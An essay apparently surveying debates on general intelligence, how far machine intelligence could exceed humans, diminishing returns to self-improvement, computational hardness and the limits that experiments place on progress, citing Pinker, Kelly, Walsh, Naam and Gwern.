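People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency as a general factor, *g*. The writer Sarah Constantin suggested that *g* might still mean something well beyond the highest human scores. Pinker, who defends using *g* to compare people, disagrees. He likens *g* to a magazine's overall rating for cars. Cars with better engines often have better sound systems too, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody could design a "supervehicle" by extending it.

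He is right that test scores are a bad guide to what machines can do. *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), a blog post responding to Chollet, notes that a program had already outperformed most people on IQ tests and predicts one with an IQ of 300 before long. Pinker thinks a few lines of code could have matched digits to symbols better than anyone in the 1970s. In people, a high score predicts other abilities because of how human brains vary, but a program can get the score without having those abilities.

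Pinker also compares superintelligence to the powers of Superman, which anyone can describe but no single kind of body could have. Aaronson replies by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a machine that will play music, store books, send messages and do difficult calculations. The sceptic could sensibly ask why one device should be able to do such different things. All of them turned out to be computation, so one device could. It is still an open question whether the different kinds of thinking have as much in common, but the computer shows that a long and varied list of abilities doesn't by itself rule out a single machine that has them all.

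### General-purpose models in late 2026

Kelly's prediction that no machine would be better than us at everything still holds at the end of 2026, but his reason for it, that breadth comes at the expense of depth, has held up less well. The leading language models are general-purpose systems that can write software, translate contracts, explain blood tests and work on research mathematics. Claude, which found the proof of VP ≠ VNP, wasn't built specially for mathematics. If breadth always came at the expense of depth, a specialised prover should have found the proof first. A general model can also hand part of a job to a specialised program, as a person does with a calculator, so it doesn't have to be the best at everything itself.

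The objection about calculators is therefore much weaker now. Narrow systems remain, but the gap between winning at one task and having a broad range of abilities has narrowed since Kelly wrote. The objection could also become impossible to answer, because if a task stops requiring intelligence as soon as a machine can do it, no machine could ever count as intelligent. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how people have raised the standard whenever a machine met it. The term AGI, which the physicist Mark Gubrud introduced in 1997, caught on as a name for flexible ability across many fields rather than skill at imitation.

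The models still do badly at some things people do well. GPT-6 Astra failed most of the silhouette-matching tasks that undergraduates always solved. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also cite manual dexterity and reliably interpreting everyday scenes. People also learn many things from far fewer examples than the models do. This uneven pattern is close to what Chilson and Schwitzgebel predicted, and no existing system meets Bostrom's definition.

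Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that people will probably keep some advantages over machines for as long as the two have different architectures. It is plausible that people will always do better at a few tasks, but it is harder to say that those tasks will be important. A little extra training made one model far better at counting blocks in a picture, so at least some of the machines' weaknesses come from what developers have chosen to train for. If people could still recognise smells better than any machine, that would be a real advantage, but few would take it as proof that human intelligence was the highest possible.

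Odd mistakes are also weaker evidence against a machine's intelligence than they look. Engineers can make an image program confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle by altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone without making people unintelligent. The comparison works for a few isolated errors, but an illusion rarely does much harm. A system that made a disastrous mistake once in every thousand decisions could be brilliant on average and still be worse than a careful person at running a power station.

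### How far above us is the ceiling?

Machines might become broadly better than people but soon reach a limit on intelligence. Kelly points out that speed, temperature and other physical quantities have limits, and asks why human intelligence couldn't already be at or near the maximum. Walsh sees no reason to think people are close to the limit, but little reason to think it must be far beyond them. Some limits, such as the speed of light, come from physics, while others seem to emerge in complicated systems. He suggests that intelligence might have limits like the one on human social groups, where each person tends to have no more than 100 to 250 stable relationships.

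Walsh is right that nobody has shown the ceiling to be high in general. But the ceiling varies by task. The best checkers players were nearly perfect, while Go professionals turned out to have a lot of room for improvement. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the ceiling were just above the human level on every task, unless something about intelligence itself caused it. Neither writer suggests what that could be.

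His case also depends on diminishing returns. If an AI system redesigns itself repeatedly and each improvement is half the size of the one before, it never gets past a fixed point. Starting from 1, it gains ½, then ¼, then ⅛, and always stays below 2. But gains can shrink without producing a ceiling. If they are ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total passes 2 after three redesigns and eventually passes any number, although reaching 10 takes more than 12,000 redesigns. Whether there is a ceiling depends on how fast the gains shrink, and Walsh has no measurement of that.

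Even in the first case, a system that started out as able as the best people and became almost twice as able, by some sensible measure, would be superhuman. Walsh, who argues against runaway growth, accepts this, and in 2016 he expected machines to surpass human intelligence in 30 or 40 years.

### The cost of harder problems

Computer scientists have a more exact reason to expect diminishing returns. Many problems become drastically harder as they get bigger. The standard example is finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Ten cities have 181,440 possible routes, and 20 cities have about 60 quadrillion. A computer that checked a billion routes a second would need about two years for 20 cities and 140 trillion years for 30. A computer a million times faster would still need 140 million years for 30 cities. If most useful thinking is like this, a vastly more powerful mind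 could solve only slightly bigger problems than we can.

Naam applied similar reasoning to AI that designs AI. Suppose that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. A designer twice as able as the original human team could then produce a mind only about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as that team, or 70% as intelligent as the designer. Gwern finds this hard to make sense of, because the AI could "design" an equally intelligent successor just by copying itself. Naam's model works better as a claim that each further gain in intelligence takes more computing than the last. But in that case progress stops only if the supply of computing stops growing.

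Gwern's main reply is that the theory usually concerns exact answers in the worst case. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible. They had also found exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities, using methods that avoid checking most of the routes. Machines overtook people at chess and Go even though those games are hard in the same way as route-finding. Gwern also quotes the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, who had suggested that people working on the hardest mathematical problems need never worry about running out of work. The 2026 proofs make that look much less certain.

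People can also often replace a hard problem with an easier one. Nobody knows a fast way to break a good modern cipher, but intelligence agencies still read encrypted messages by intercepting computers in the post and installing bugs, exploiting mistakes in software, or obtaining the keys through the courts. A more intelligent attacker wouldn't have to be better at the mathematics if it was better at finding these alternatives. Walsh is right that approximation has limits too, and that some problems would be too hard even for a superhuman mind, but those problems are also too hard for people, so they don't help us keep up.

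A small advantage can also add up over many steps. Suppose a project takes 100 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time would be hard to tell apart, on any single step, from someone who is right 99.9% of the time, but the first would finish about 37% of such projects and the second about 90%. With 1,000 steps, the first would almost never succeed, while the second would still succeed about 37% of the time.

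Gwern sees the same pattern in animals. A mouse has about 71 million neurons, a cat 760 million and a person 86 billion. The cat has almost 11 times as many as the mouse but isn't 11 times as clever in any obvious way, so extra neurons probably brought diminishing returns. Yet people, with 113 times as many neurons as a cat, have transformed the planet. The comparison is loose, since brains differ in more than their number of neurons and much of what people have achieved depended on culture. But it does show that enormous consequences are possible even when the returns to brainpower shrink.

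The need for experiments also limits what greater intelligence can achieve. Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems such as ageing "thinkism", and argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by thinking about existing papers. A better thinker could still choose better experiments. If each experiment has two possible outcomes, ten well-chosen ones can pick out the right explanation from 1,024 candidates, while testing the candidates one at a time could take over a thousand. But nine experiments can't guarantee the right answer, however intelligently they are chosen, and greater intelligence can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.
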